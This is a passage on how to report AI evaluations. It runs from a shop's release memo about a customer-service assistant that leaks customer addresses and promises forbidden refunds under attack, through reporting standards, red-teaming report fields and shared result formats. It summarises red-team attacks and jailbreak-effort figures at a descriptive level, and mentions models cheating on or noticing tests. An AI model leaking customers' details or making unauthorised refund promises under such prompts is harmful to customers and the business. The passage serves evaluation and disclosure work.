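> We recommend releasing neither build A nor build B of the customer-service assistant yet, because both sometimes give a customer's name and address to anyone who has the order number. The version that customers use now has the same order lookup and may have the same flaw, so the developers should check it today. Each build leaked customer details in 10 of 260 replies, and our limit allows no confirmed leak. Build A promised a forbidden refund in 50 of 740 replies, or 6.8% (interval 4.3% to 9.2%), and build B did so in 30 of 740,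 or 4.1% (2.1% to 6.0%). Both refund results are undecided, because our limit requires the whole interval to be below 5%. Neither build paid a forbidden refund. Build B is the better one to repair because it promises fewer of them. These are success rates for attacks that we chose, and they don't predict how many customers will get a bad reply. We didn't test honest customers who ask about return deadlines, attackers who change their message after a refusal, attempts to run up our bill for the language model, or, apart from two prompts, requests for customer details in other languages. We would recommend build B if the order lookup rejected other customers' orders, 300 new prompts produced no leak, and a larger test put refund promises below the limit. In place of the larger test, the head of customer service could accept the refund risk in writing for three months, but nobody can waive the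 limit on leaks. We will review the recommendation if the assistant pays a forbidden refund in the retest or the host changes the model. The release manager makes the decision, and the lead developer of the order system is responsible for the repair. Findings 1 to 3 in the technical report give the details.

The overall attack success rates of 6% and 4% don't appear, because neither limit refers to them and they would hide the leaks. The warning about the live version is near the top because it can't wait for the release meeting.

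### Reports from outside

Customers and independent researchers will find failures that the test team missed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report for people outside the company that makes an AI system, so that flaws are easier to submit, reproduce and sort. It also calls for disclosure programs that protect researchers from legal action, and for a way to send reports to other organisations that the same flaw may affect.

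An outsider can't complete the shop's own finding record, because they don't know the build, the system prompt or the temperature. They can supply other information that lets the shop fill in the rest:

- the time and conversation number, so that staff can find the log;
- the exact messages and replies;
- how many times they tried and how often it worked;
- who could come to harm, and whether a real person's details appeared;
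- whether they have told anyone else or plan to publish.

Whether a jailbreak is public can affect its severity rating. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily attackers could find it, while a public one gets the maximum score. Its severity level can therefore rise when somebody publishes it, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

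The form should also tell people which reports the shop wants. Microsoft and Anthropic both treat tricks that only reveal a system prompt as out of scope, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. But OWASP's top ten includes hidden context exposure, which seems to cover the same thing. The shop might reasonably ask for such reports if its system prompt contains anything it wouldn't want a customer to read.

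Staff should reproduce an outsider's report by hand and check it against the existing findings before they open a new finding. If a customer reports the address leak next week, staff should file the report under finding 1. The report would also show that the flaw had reached the live version.

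## What a complete evaluation report contains

An evaluation report has to contain everything an outside reader, or an auditor two years later, needs to judge the result, because they can't ask the test team about gaps as an in-house engineer can. Several groups have published guidance on what to include. They disagree on how long a report should be and how much it should disclose, but a team can combine their advice into one contents list.

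*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance. It sets a standard for how model reports describe benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Drafts went to 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies for comment. Little of the standard is specific to weapons, so most of it can be used for other evaluations.

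### STREAM's 28 criteria

| Category | Criteria | What a reader should find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and the threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample item with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of items; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and who checked it; three criteria for human graders and three for a judge |
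| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version; the active safeguards and any attempts to get past them; the prompts, tools, settings and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Suitable summary numbers; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Three criteria for a comparison with people, or two for explaining why there is none and what to use instead |
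| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have changed it; a forecast; the time the team had to consider the results before release; disagreements |

A single test rarely has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. A test with written answers, a judge and a human baseline has to meet 23, while a multiple-choice test without a human baseline has to meet 19.

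Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller description. A report gets 1 point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing if it misses any part of the minimum. For example, the shop's report gets half a point if it says only that two experienced customer-service clerks checked the judge's scores. It gets the full point if it also gives a measure of agreement and the share of replies the clerks checked. It gets nothing if it gives the measure but leaves out who did the checking.

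Graders score each test separately, but they can score the five criteria on interpretation once for the whole report. They count only what is in the model report. If a company uses a public benchmark and leaves out the human scores that its creators published, the company gets no credit for a baseline. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from having to collect the evidence from several places.

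McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. An average can hide a serious gap. A report that fully meets 20 of 23 criteria and fails the other three scores 87%, but if those three are the ones on elicitation, readers can't tell which version of the model the team tested or how hard it tried to elicit the model's capabilities. Showing the marks by category is better. A perfect score doesn't measure the model's safety or the test's quality, because STREAM covers only the reporting.

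### A model example: what a score of 60% would mean

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample text for every criterion. One describes an invented multiple-choice test on solving problems in a biology laboratory. Before running it, the evaluators registered with an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. Science undergraduates score 60% on this test, and choosing from a list of answers is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that scores below the students is therefore unlikely to be able to help with that work.

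In the sample text, a score of 60% or more is only slight evidence that the model has the ability, and a reason to test further. The text also includes the caveat that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that someone making a weapon would probably not use.

Even a threshold set in advance is meaningful only if the report describes the elicitation. In another of the sample texts, an invented model scores 47.3% with the standard setup, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with that scaffold, higher limits and the best of five answers. If the 60% threshold applied to this test, only the first two scores would rule out the ability.

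The third score in the sample text on elicitation, 63.7%, is a "best of five" result, which means that the evaluators generate five answers and keep the one with the highest score. A real attacker has no answer key and may not know which of the five to trust, so the 63.7% is closer to an upper limit on what the model can do than to what an attacker would get from it.

### Other published guidance

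Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and grouped the problems under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. To address these, they proposed EvalCards in November 2025. Each is a short card for one model that lists its input and output types, the languages tested, capability and safety results, and any third-party risk assessments. Each result appears with its benchmark, metric and prompting method.

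They also explain why older formats don't fit general-purpose models. FactSheets, a format from 2019, describes a whole AI service, including how customers use it and how the company monitors it, so many of its fields don't apply to a model on its own. The same fields could be useful to the shop, which runs a service.

NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, evaluators should quantify uncertainty, share details of the test, consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In July, the international network of AI institutes still cited AI 800-2 as an initial public draft.

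The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote a guide for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guide gives detailed advice on what to record, but it has no chapter on writing the report and does not cover how to interpret results.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces NIST AI 200-2, a draft on how to design tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organization follows four stages to build an assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, that suits its goals. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to what the organization wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. The method could help the shop decide to test honest customers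 as well as attackers, but it is for planning an assessment and can't replace a checklist for the report.

| Document | Scope | Length | Intended reader | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues: STREAM | Reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests | 28 criteria, with a three-page template | Developers who write model reports, and outsiders who judge them | Version 1, August 2025 |
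| Dhar and colleagues: EvalCards | Summary of one general-purpose model's results | One card per model | Developers, users and regulators | Preliminary format, November 2025 |
| NIST: AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests, from objective to report | Three parts and a glossary | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: best-practice guide | Running existing automated tests | 20 pages | Third-party evaluators | Published July 2026 |
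| NIST: AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment for one organization's needs | A four-stage method with a worked example | Organizations that test or use AI systems | Draft, August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |

### The contents list

This list draws on the published guidance and on the problems that log review tends to uncover. STREAM covers parts of log review, limits and conflicts of interest, but has no separate criteria for any of them.

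| Item | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and threat | The decision that the test informs; who might cause harm, how, and with what resources | A reader applies the result to a risk that the team never tested |
| Test construction | The number of items, their origin, how the team chose them, and a typical example | The team can drop difficult items without anyone noticing |
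| Target and access | The version, host, system prompt, tools and filters, and any difference from the product | A reader takes a result for one system as a result for another |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, retries, limits, and the effort to get past safeguards | A weak attempt makes the model look weak |
| Scoring and its validation | The scoring rule, the judge's model and prompt, and its error rates against human labels | A reader mistakes the judge's errors for the system's behavior |
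| Baselines | How people, the current version or another model did on the same items | Nobody can tell whether a score is high or low |
| Results with uncertainty | Counts, rates, intervals, the number of runs and the worst results | A reader mistakes luck for a real difference |
| Log-review findings | What the team searched for, how many runs had problems, and what it did with them | Broken tools, refusals and cheating distort the score |
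| Limits | What the team didn't test, and known faults in what it did | A reader assumes that an untested risk is a small one |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, its evidence, and the results that would have changed it | The team can reach the same conclusion whatever the results |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, who did the work, and who could change or block the report | A reader takes a company's view of its own product as independent |

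#### Purpose, test items and target

McCaslin and colleagues' sample threat is a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 to spend. The shop could describe a customer with an ordinary account and a free evening who wants a refund the policy forbids. "Malicious users" would be too vague for a reader to check whether the 200 prompts resemble what such people would try.

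A team that used only part of a longer list of prompts has to explain how it chose that part. Suppose the shop has 500 prompts and runs 200. A random choice is fine, but if the team kept the 200 that the last build handled best, the new build's score will look too good. The printed example should also be typical. In the sample text, the evaluators note that their question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. The shop should likewise print an ordinary attack rather than the most startling one.

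A report on a general-purpose model should ideally include results with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards suggest what could happen if an attacker gets past them. But they don't always show the most a model can do, because removing safeguards can make it worse at the task. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests.

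#### Elicitation and scoring

A team that tunes its prompts on the same items it reports results for will overestimate how well those prompts work on new items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final result. With 200 test prompts, this split would leave the shop 40 to 60 for the final result, far too few to check its 5% limit on refund promises. The network says the percentages are only a starting point. The shop would do better to write separate test prompts for tuning and keep all 200 for the final run.

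The report should also list the settings the team tried and rejected, so that readers can see whether the final score came from the first reasonable setup or the best of thirty.

STREAM gives full credit for any suitable measure of agreement between an automated judge and people. Its sample text reports a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the judge and three biologists. This shows that they ranked the answers similarly, but a judge that scored every answer ten points too high could have the same correlation. If the result depends on a threshold such as 60%, those extra points could change it. The report should include the judge's confusion matrix instead.

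#### Baselines and results

In another sample text, 15 experts took the test and averaged 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. They had up to eight hours, could use the internet but no AI assistants, and earned $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. These details matter because bored or rushed experts would score lower, which would make the model look more dangerous by comparison.

The invented model's score of 47.3% has an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. If both scores come from the same test, the experts lead by 14.7 points, but the lead could plausibly be from about 3 to 26 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 15 experts. A report with just the two averages would not show this uncertainty.

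The shop could give its 200 messages to several of its clerks and count how often they promise a forbidden refund. The executives might find that more informative than any comparison between builds. If the shop compares each build only with the previous one, standards can slip gradually. A rule that lets each build be one percentage point worse than the last would allow the attack success rate to rise from 4% to 9% in five releases. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect when developers compare new models only with other models.

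STREAM also lets evaluators choose how to express uncertainty, so the report has to explain what an interval covers. In the sample text, the model's interval is about as wide as the variation between its ten runs would produce, so it seems to cover only that variation and not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Princeton University researchers want reports to include the worst outcomes and how widely failures vary in severity, because an average counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as equal failures. They also want evaluators to say whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to draft refunds for a clerk to approve, but not to issue them on its own.

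#### Log review, interpretation and interests

A report could get full marks on STREAM even if nobody had searched the transcripts for cheating or broken tools. The team should therefore report what it searched for, how it checked the log scanner, how many runs had problems, and the score with and without those runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report, next to the results, any remark by the model that it was being tested.

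Transcripts can also show which kind of failure is most common. Princeton University researchers examined transcripts from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. A shop using one of these models needs to know this and could not learn it from the accuracy scores.

In the interpretation, the team has to name the results that would have changed its conclusion. Before the tests in the sample text, the evaluators give two government institutes a list of five conditions, and the model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three. One condition is that attackers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. The report should also mention anyone on the team who disagreed. In the sample, three of eight members object, each for a different reason, and the report explains who reviewed their objections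 and what changed as a result.

STREAM also has a criterion for how long the team had to consider the results before release, because a few hours would suggest that the results had little influence on the decision. Another criterion requires a forecast of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months through better prompts and tools. For models with public weights, the forecast should cover 12 to 24 months, since the developer can't withdraw such a model after release.

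Readers can't easily judge an evaluator's independence unless the report states who could change its text. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because it includes a disclosure about OpenAI's approval. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to name a team that answers challenges, link to a form for submitting them, and publish deadlines for a decision. The shop's report could include the same information in two lines.

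A team can write most of the evaluation report before the run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines preregistration to include reviewing and approving a draft of the report before the evaluators get access to the model. By drafting everything except the results, a team can notice that it has no human baseline while it still has time to collect one.

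### A short card or a full report

A busy reader is more likely to read a card than a long report. Dhar and colleagues want reports to be easy to write, read and find, without forcing small developers to run expensive new tests. McCaslin and colleagues respond to the concern about effort by saying that a writer can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, but a developer with ten tests has to write those sentences for each one.

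One completed EvalCard, for the language model Qwen3-4B-Base, lists 63 languages and 11 capability results, six of which lack a metric. Every field under safety and third-party assessment contains "N.A", a gap that a reader can see in seconds on a short card but might miss in a long report.

The same card has no columns for the number of items, the uncertainty, the judge or a human baseline. A reader can see that the model scored 84.8 on a mathematics test, but can't tell whether another model that scored 83 is worse. For a decision with serious consequences, a card is useful only as the front page of a full report.

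The two groups also disagree about links. A card can link to a separate description of each benchmark, but markers using STREAM ignore anything outside the report. Links keep a report short, but they break, and Dhar and colleagues themselves list outdated links as a problem. The safest approach is to include in the report whatever a reader needs to judge the result and link to the rest.

### A fixed checklist or optional fields

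A fixed checklist lets a regulator compare reports from different developers and lets a marker see what is missing. But a developer can also learn to satisfy the wording without being informative. To make this harder, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as how the developer made the test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. Five people then used a near-final version of the checklist to mark two model reports, and the researchers clarified the wording in response.

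Evaluation reports need some flexibility in their fields, because a field about pathogens that belongs in a weapons test is no use to a shop testing how its AI handles refund policy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), accepts that evaluators will differ in what they disclose and proposes general principles for all of them. NIST AI 200-2 allows more flexibility by having each organization build its own assessment.

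Optional fields make it hard to tell why something is missing. "N.A" on an EvalCard could mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and didn't publish the result, or had no reason to run it. STREAM has a weaker form of this problem because some of its requirements hold only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has wrongly skipped one.

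A good compromise is to fix the headings and let the writer leave a section empty only if they explain why. STREAM already works this way in places. For example, a report without a human baseline can earn full marks if the evaluators explain why they didn't collect one and give readers something else to compare the score with. The shop could write, "We have no human baseline because the clerks were busy with the holiday season. We will collect one in January." Unlike an empty field, this gives an auditor something to check in February.

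### Publishing or withholding hazardous detail

The Princeton University researchers argue that without transcripts, nobody can properly assess an agent's safety or its compliance with rules. But a transcript of a successful attack may also help other attackers. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out dangerous details without losing marks if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

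A redacted example can still be informative. In one sample text, the writers black out the pathogen, genes and laboratory steps but keep the structure of the question and the approximate length of each missing passage. A reader can tell that the test requires a long, detailed procedure without learning how to carry it out.

When an outside body reviews a developer's material, a useful statement from the reviewers covers what they examined, how long they had, and whether they agree with the developer's conclusion. Confirming only that they have seen the material would show that it exists, but not that it supports the conclusion.

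Evaluators may also withhold test items for reasons other than danger. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private so that they don't end up in the training data of future models. Companies also want to protect their methods. The report should give the reason for each omission, because otherwise a developer could hide an embarrassing result and let readers assume it was withheld for safety. The shop can publish the counts and one attack that no longer works, and show an auditor the rest.

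### What red-teaming reports need in addition

None of the benchmark standards is enough for red-teaming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red-teaming from its guide, even when it is automated. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their criteria to apply to red-teaming, but warn that they aren't sufficient and that some may not be needed.

The criteria on the threat, target, safeguards and interpretation work well for red-teaming. The criteria on test items fit poorly, because a red-teamer makes up each attack after reading the last reply, so there is no fixed list to count or sample from. A confidence interval has little meaning for attacks that one person invented in a particular order. A red-teaming result depends on four things that a benchmark report has little reason to cover.

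| Addition | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | The testers' experience, and any attacker model or other tools they used | A reader takes the failure of beginners as proof that experts would fail |
| Time | Hours per person, number of attempts, and time until each finding | An afternoon's work looks the same as a month's |
| Access | Accounts, documents, code, active filters and limits on the number of messages | A reader can't tell whether a real attacker could do the same |
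| Stopping rule | When the testers would stop, and whether they decided this in advance | The number of findings reflects when they stopped |

STREAM requires evaluators to describe how hard they tried to get past the safeguards. Its sample text lists 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around content filters, and 3 ways to recover knowledge that the developer had tried to remove. It puts the effort at six weeks and 240 person-hours, which is equivalent to one person working full time. A reader couldn't work that out without the hours, and still doesn't know how skilled the testers were.

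The stopping rule can distort a success rate as well as a count. Suppose every attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working, and each tester stops at the first success. Some testers succeed on the first try and record a rate of 100%, while others need 30 tries and record about 3%. The average recorded rate across many testers is about 26%, more than twice the true chance. A better report gives how long each tester took to succeed and includes those who never did.

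For the shop, the additional part of the report could read as follows (the details are invented):

> Two testers attacked build B for 40 hours each between 9 and 20 November. One has tested web applications for six years, and the other is a customer-service clerk with no security training. Both used ordinary customer accounts and the public chat window with all filters on. Neither had seen the system prompt or the code. They chose their own attacks, with two goals: to get a forbidden refund and to get another customer's details. We set the 40-hour limit in advance. The specialist got another customer's address after 50 minutes and the clerk after 3 hours. Neither got the assistant to pay a forbidden refund. The restricted archive contains all 1,140 attempts, including the failures.

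The release manager can see from this paragraph that an untrained person could find the address leak in a morning. The absence of paid refunds is weaker evidence, because a few determined customers could spend more than the testers' 80 hours in a week, and the two testers may have missed an approach that a third would have tried.

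## Sharing results in a common format

Readers often want to compare numbers across evaluation reports. Two numbers with the same label may not be comparable, because the teams may have calculated them differently and the label rarely shows how.

### Two perplexities from the same loss

Perplexity is a common measure of how well a language model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Batzner and colleagues compare two programs that calculate it for Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. One gives 5.47 and the other 8.79. Both start from the same total loss, which adds up a penalty for every piece of text that the model thought unlikely:

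perplexity = exp(total loss / number of units)

The first program divides the total loss by the number of tokens, and the second divides it by the number of words. The two results imply about 1.28 tokens per word, so the average loss is 1.70 per token and 2.17 per word, and taking the exponential widens the gap.

Researchers often use perplexity to check how much compression harms a model. Suppose a compressed version of Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 6.0 per token, which is worse than the original's 5.47. A reader who compared it with 8.79, the original's perplexity per word, would conclude that compression had improved the model.

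The unit also affects comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. This is twice Llama's perplexity per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word, because the two models split text into tokens differently.

The shop has the same problem with build A, whose attack success rate is 6% per reply and 15% per prompt. Other people can use either number only if the shop publishes the definition with it, preferably in a machine-readable format.

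### What a record contains

Every Eval Ever, the shared format from the same paper, has a public database on Hugging Face. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives its launch date as February 2026. The coalition brings together people from many institutions who want to improve how evaluators report results. Each record is a JSON file that covers one run of one model, with the information in five blocks. A record for build A could look like this:

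| Block | Question | Entry for build A |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and how? | The shop, from its own test run |
| Model | Which model, and how did the evaluator reach it? | The language model's name and version, its maker and its host |
| Configuration | Which settings? | Temperature, limit on reply length, tools, five replies per prompt |
| Results | What do the scores mean? | Forbidden refunds: 50 of 740 replies, interval 4.3% to 9.2%. Customer details: 10 of 260. Lower is better. The judge's model and prompt |
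| Individual results (optional) | What happened on each item? | 1,000 prompts and replies with their scores |

Most of the table is easy to fill in, but two entries need thought. The source block has a field for the evaluator's relationship to the model. "First party" is the more honest entry because the shop built the assistant and wants it to score well, though it could call itself a third party since it didn't make the language model. The model block has no dedicated field for a finished application, so the shop has to put the build, the system prompt's revision and the filters under "additional details". If it leaves them out, readers may think the result is for the bare model.

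The results block prevents several common misreadings. It records whether a lower score is better, which matters if one team publishes a 6% attack success rate and another a 94% pass rate. It can also store a metric's parameters, so the shop could record hit@1 and hit@5 as the same metric with k set to 1 or 5. Nobody would then mistake 6% and 15% for a disagreement.

Only a few fields are mandatory, including the model, the evaluation software and the results. Contributors can leave the rest blank, which keeps valuable data in the system, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. A stricter format would exclude most existing results. On average across the database's 31 source formats, only 23% of a format's rows give the temperature and 27% name the company that hosted the model.

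### From the summary to individual replies

The summary file links to a companion file of individual results and stores that file's row count and checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Every row includes the run's identifier and can include the identifier of one result, so a reader can trace the 10 leaks in 260 replies to the individual replies. If the shop also published the overall rate of 6%, each reply would count toward two results and need a row for each, so the companion file would need 2,000 rows.

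Each row can also contain a hash, a code that the software computes from the prompt and the reference answer. Build A's five replies to one prompt share a hash, so an outsider can group them and calculate a proper interval. Hashes also let people match items across organizations that number their prompts differently.

Individual results allow analyses that a summary score doesn't. Batzner and colleagues used 69 models' answers to the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond to estimate each question's difficulty. They did the same for a word-guessing test, found that its items were generally harder and more varied, and concluded that it would probably stay useful for longer.

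### Converters

Every Eval Ever has converters for Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, and contributors have written others for public leaderboards. The shop could convert its Inspect log automatically, but a converter has to make choices that can change what a row means.

- **Inspect.** If the log contains a combined score for a prompt's repeats, the converter uses that before the score of the single reply. For a prompt that broke build A twice in five tries, all five rows could then show 0.4 instead of two ones and three zeros. The average would still be right, but nobody could tell from the scores which replies were the successful attacks.
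- **lm-evaluation-harness.** The converter includes individual results only on request. If a row has no numeric score, it enters zero and marks the answer as incorrect, so a scoring fault can look like a wrong answer.
- **HELM.** The converter combines several files from each run. If the optional file of totals is missing, the summary may have no results.

After converting a log, the team should compare a few rows with the original, including a prompt with mixed results and an item the scorer couldn't score.

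None of the listed converters reads output from garak, PyRIT or promptfoo, but a team can write its own. The format can store long conversations and tool calls, but it has no dedicated fields for the attacker's skill, the stopping rule or the severity of a finding. A red-teaming record would therefore depend heavily on free text that other people's software can't interpret.

### Validation and corrections

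Contributors can check a file on their own computer before they submit it. On submission, a validator checks for wrong data types and missing mandatory fields or companion files, and warns of likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the record. These checks mostly concern form. If the shop typed 0.6 instead of 0.06 for build A, the file would still be valid, because both numbers lie between 0 and 1.

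The database can keep contradictory results. For example, LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores are separate records, with a different harness listed in each. The maintainers don't decide which of two sound runs is correct.

Batzner and colleagues had not faced a dispute over a record when they wrote their paper, so their rules for corrections are a proposal. Nobody may change an accepted score, because other people may already have used it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. If the shop published build A's rate as 6.0% and later corrected a judge's error, readers would find both the old record and the new one with 5.9%. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a reason.

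That last rule helps research but is risky for the shop, because if the companion file contained a real customer's address, a retraction wouldn't remove it. The shop should publish only the summary and keep the individual replies in its restricted archive.

### Rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks

Sharing old results can save money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost about $220,000 at mid-range prices, assuming 1,000 short questions per test and a judge. But reusing old scores makes sense only if they mean what they seem to mean.

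The researchers' comparison with HELM's official records tested this. They converted the official results and their own, for Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, to the common format, matched the items by hash, and counted how often the two scores for an item agreed. Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 had matching items. Scores still differed on some of those, and the causes varied:

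| Benchmark | What differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching | No items in common, for any of the three models | A different version of a data library put the rows in another order before the random draw |
| SyntheticReasoning-Natural, with Pythia | The official replies were empty | Each reply began with a line break, at which HELM cut the text off |
| WikiFact | About 8% of scores, for every model | The settings called for random variation in the replies |
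| Several others, mostly with Pythia | A small share of the answers | Unknown; possibly the software that ran the model |

Entity-Matching is the task of deciding whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the new one each had 1,000 items with the same identifiers, but the content differed for every identifier. Comparing the runs by identifier would have paired unrelated questions and still produced a believable percentage. The researchers confirmed the cause by running HELM with both versions of the library.

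For Pythia's empty replies, the hash showed that both runs used the same questions, and the individual results showed what had gone wrong. The shared record didn't include the official run's host, so the researchers had to trace it through HELM's files and code. These indicated that the official run had used a model hosted by an outside company, while the new run used a local copy.

The disagreement on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, isn't necessarily a fault. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on it with this probability:

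p² + (1 − p)²

If the model gets an item right half the time, the two runs agree on it only half the time. If it gets an item right 4% of the time, they agree about 92% of the time, which is close to the rate the researchers observed. The runs weren't quite equivalent, because the official files contained only one reply per item, although the settings asked for five, while the new run kept all five.

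High agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared scores, not the replies themselves. Two different wrong answers count as agreement, so on a difficult test, runs can agree almost perfectly even when their replies have little in common.

### How Evaluation Cards organizes the scores

A database with many thousands of records does little to help someone decide whether to trust one score. Evaluation Cards, a website that Reuel and colleagues presented in June 2026, adds context to these records. It is a different project from EvalCards. It combines run records from Every Eval Ever with model catalogs and benchmark descriptions that a language model writes from papers and dataset pages.

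The software first has to work out which names refer to the same thing. Batzner and colleagues' list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Combined, they would have 1,214 results and move into second place, ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. Evaluation Cards ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, then looks up names in a table of known variants. In a manual check, it identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks correctly. The developers had refined the matching rules on the same data, so accuracy may be lower for new records.

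Each score then gets a path with up to five levels:

1. the family of related benchmarks;
2. the composite, if the benchmark is part of a larger index;
3. the benchmark itself;
4. the split, meaning a part of the benchmark;
5. the metric.

A claim about GPT-5's score on "MATH" might lead to the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis index, the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced part, and accuracy. For build A, "customer details" would be a split of the shop's test, with a separate score for the leaks. The software also labels averages as summaries, so that HELM's mean score for a model isn't listed as another benchmark.

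### The four signals

Evaluation Cards computes four signals from these records. It gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

| Signal | What it checks | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record contain basic settings for a rerun? | A flag if the temperature or the limit on reply length is missing; for agents, also the harness, the plan and the limits of the run |
| Completeness | How much documentation does the benchmark have? | The average over 28 fields, each scored from 0 to 1 |
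| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Developer, independent party or a collaboration; whether anyone else reported it; known risks of the benchmark |
| Comparability | Do reported scores agree? | A flag if the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale |

The system checks whether scores are comparable across setups and across the parties reporting them. The threshold for flagging a difference is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It flags GPT-5's MATH-500 results because three organizations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

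A record without a reproducibility flag may still be impossible to reproduce. If the shop published all five settings for its agent but withheld the system prompt, nobody else could repeat the test.

Visitors first see the summary view, which explains in plain language what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended users. The research view adds the metric's details and lists the settings that differ when two scores conflict. If a developer and an outside evaluator both test a model on the same benchmark, the EvalEval Coalition keeps both results side by side. Each record also has a link for suggesting corrections.

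### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 results on 635 benchmarks. The main findings use different units, which are easy to confuse:

| Finding | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | Combination of model, benchmark and metric | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Documentation | Benchmark | Median completeness of 10.7% |
| Only one party reported a score | Pair of model and benchmark | 98.2% of 49,865 |
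| Scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | Metric that several organizations reported for the same model and benchmark | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

The 96.5% figure is strong evidence that the public record rarely contains enough detail to repeat a test. But a missing setting doesn't prove that the test was bad or that the evaluator kept the setting secret. The setting may be in a paper's appendix that no converter read. For agents, the plan and the limits were missing from every result, which could reflect a gap in the data collection as well as poor reporting.

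Developers and independent evaluators had both reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent records contained 16.6% of them on average. Developers seem to publish less about their settings, though some of the gap may come from how the results reached the database.

The median of 10.7% is the score of a benchmark with 3 of the 28 fields filled. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically written description. In the GPT-5 example, benchmarks with a description averaged 93% and the others 11%. The median therefore seems to reflect mainly whether the system had written a description yet. A benchmark with an excellent paper but no description could score as low as one with no documentation.

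The 181 cases are less than half a percent of the combinations in the audit, and they aren't a random sample, since popular models are more likely to have scores from several organizations. The last row therefore doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. Among model-benchmark pairs with several reporters, only 7.2% show a large difference.

First-party results without an independent check were most common for agents (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. A buyer looking up an AI agent's results is therefore more likely to find only the developer's own figures than someone looking up a safety score.

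### What a 5% threshold misses

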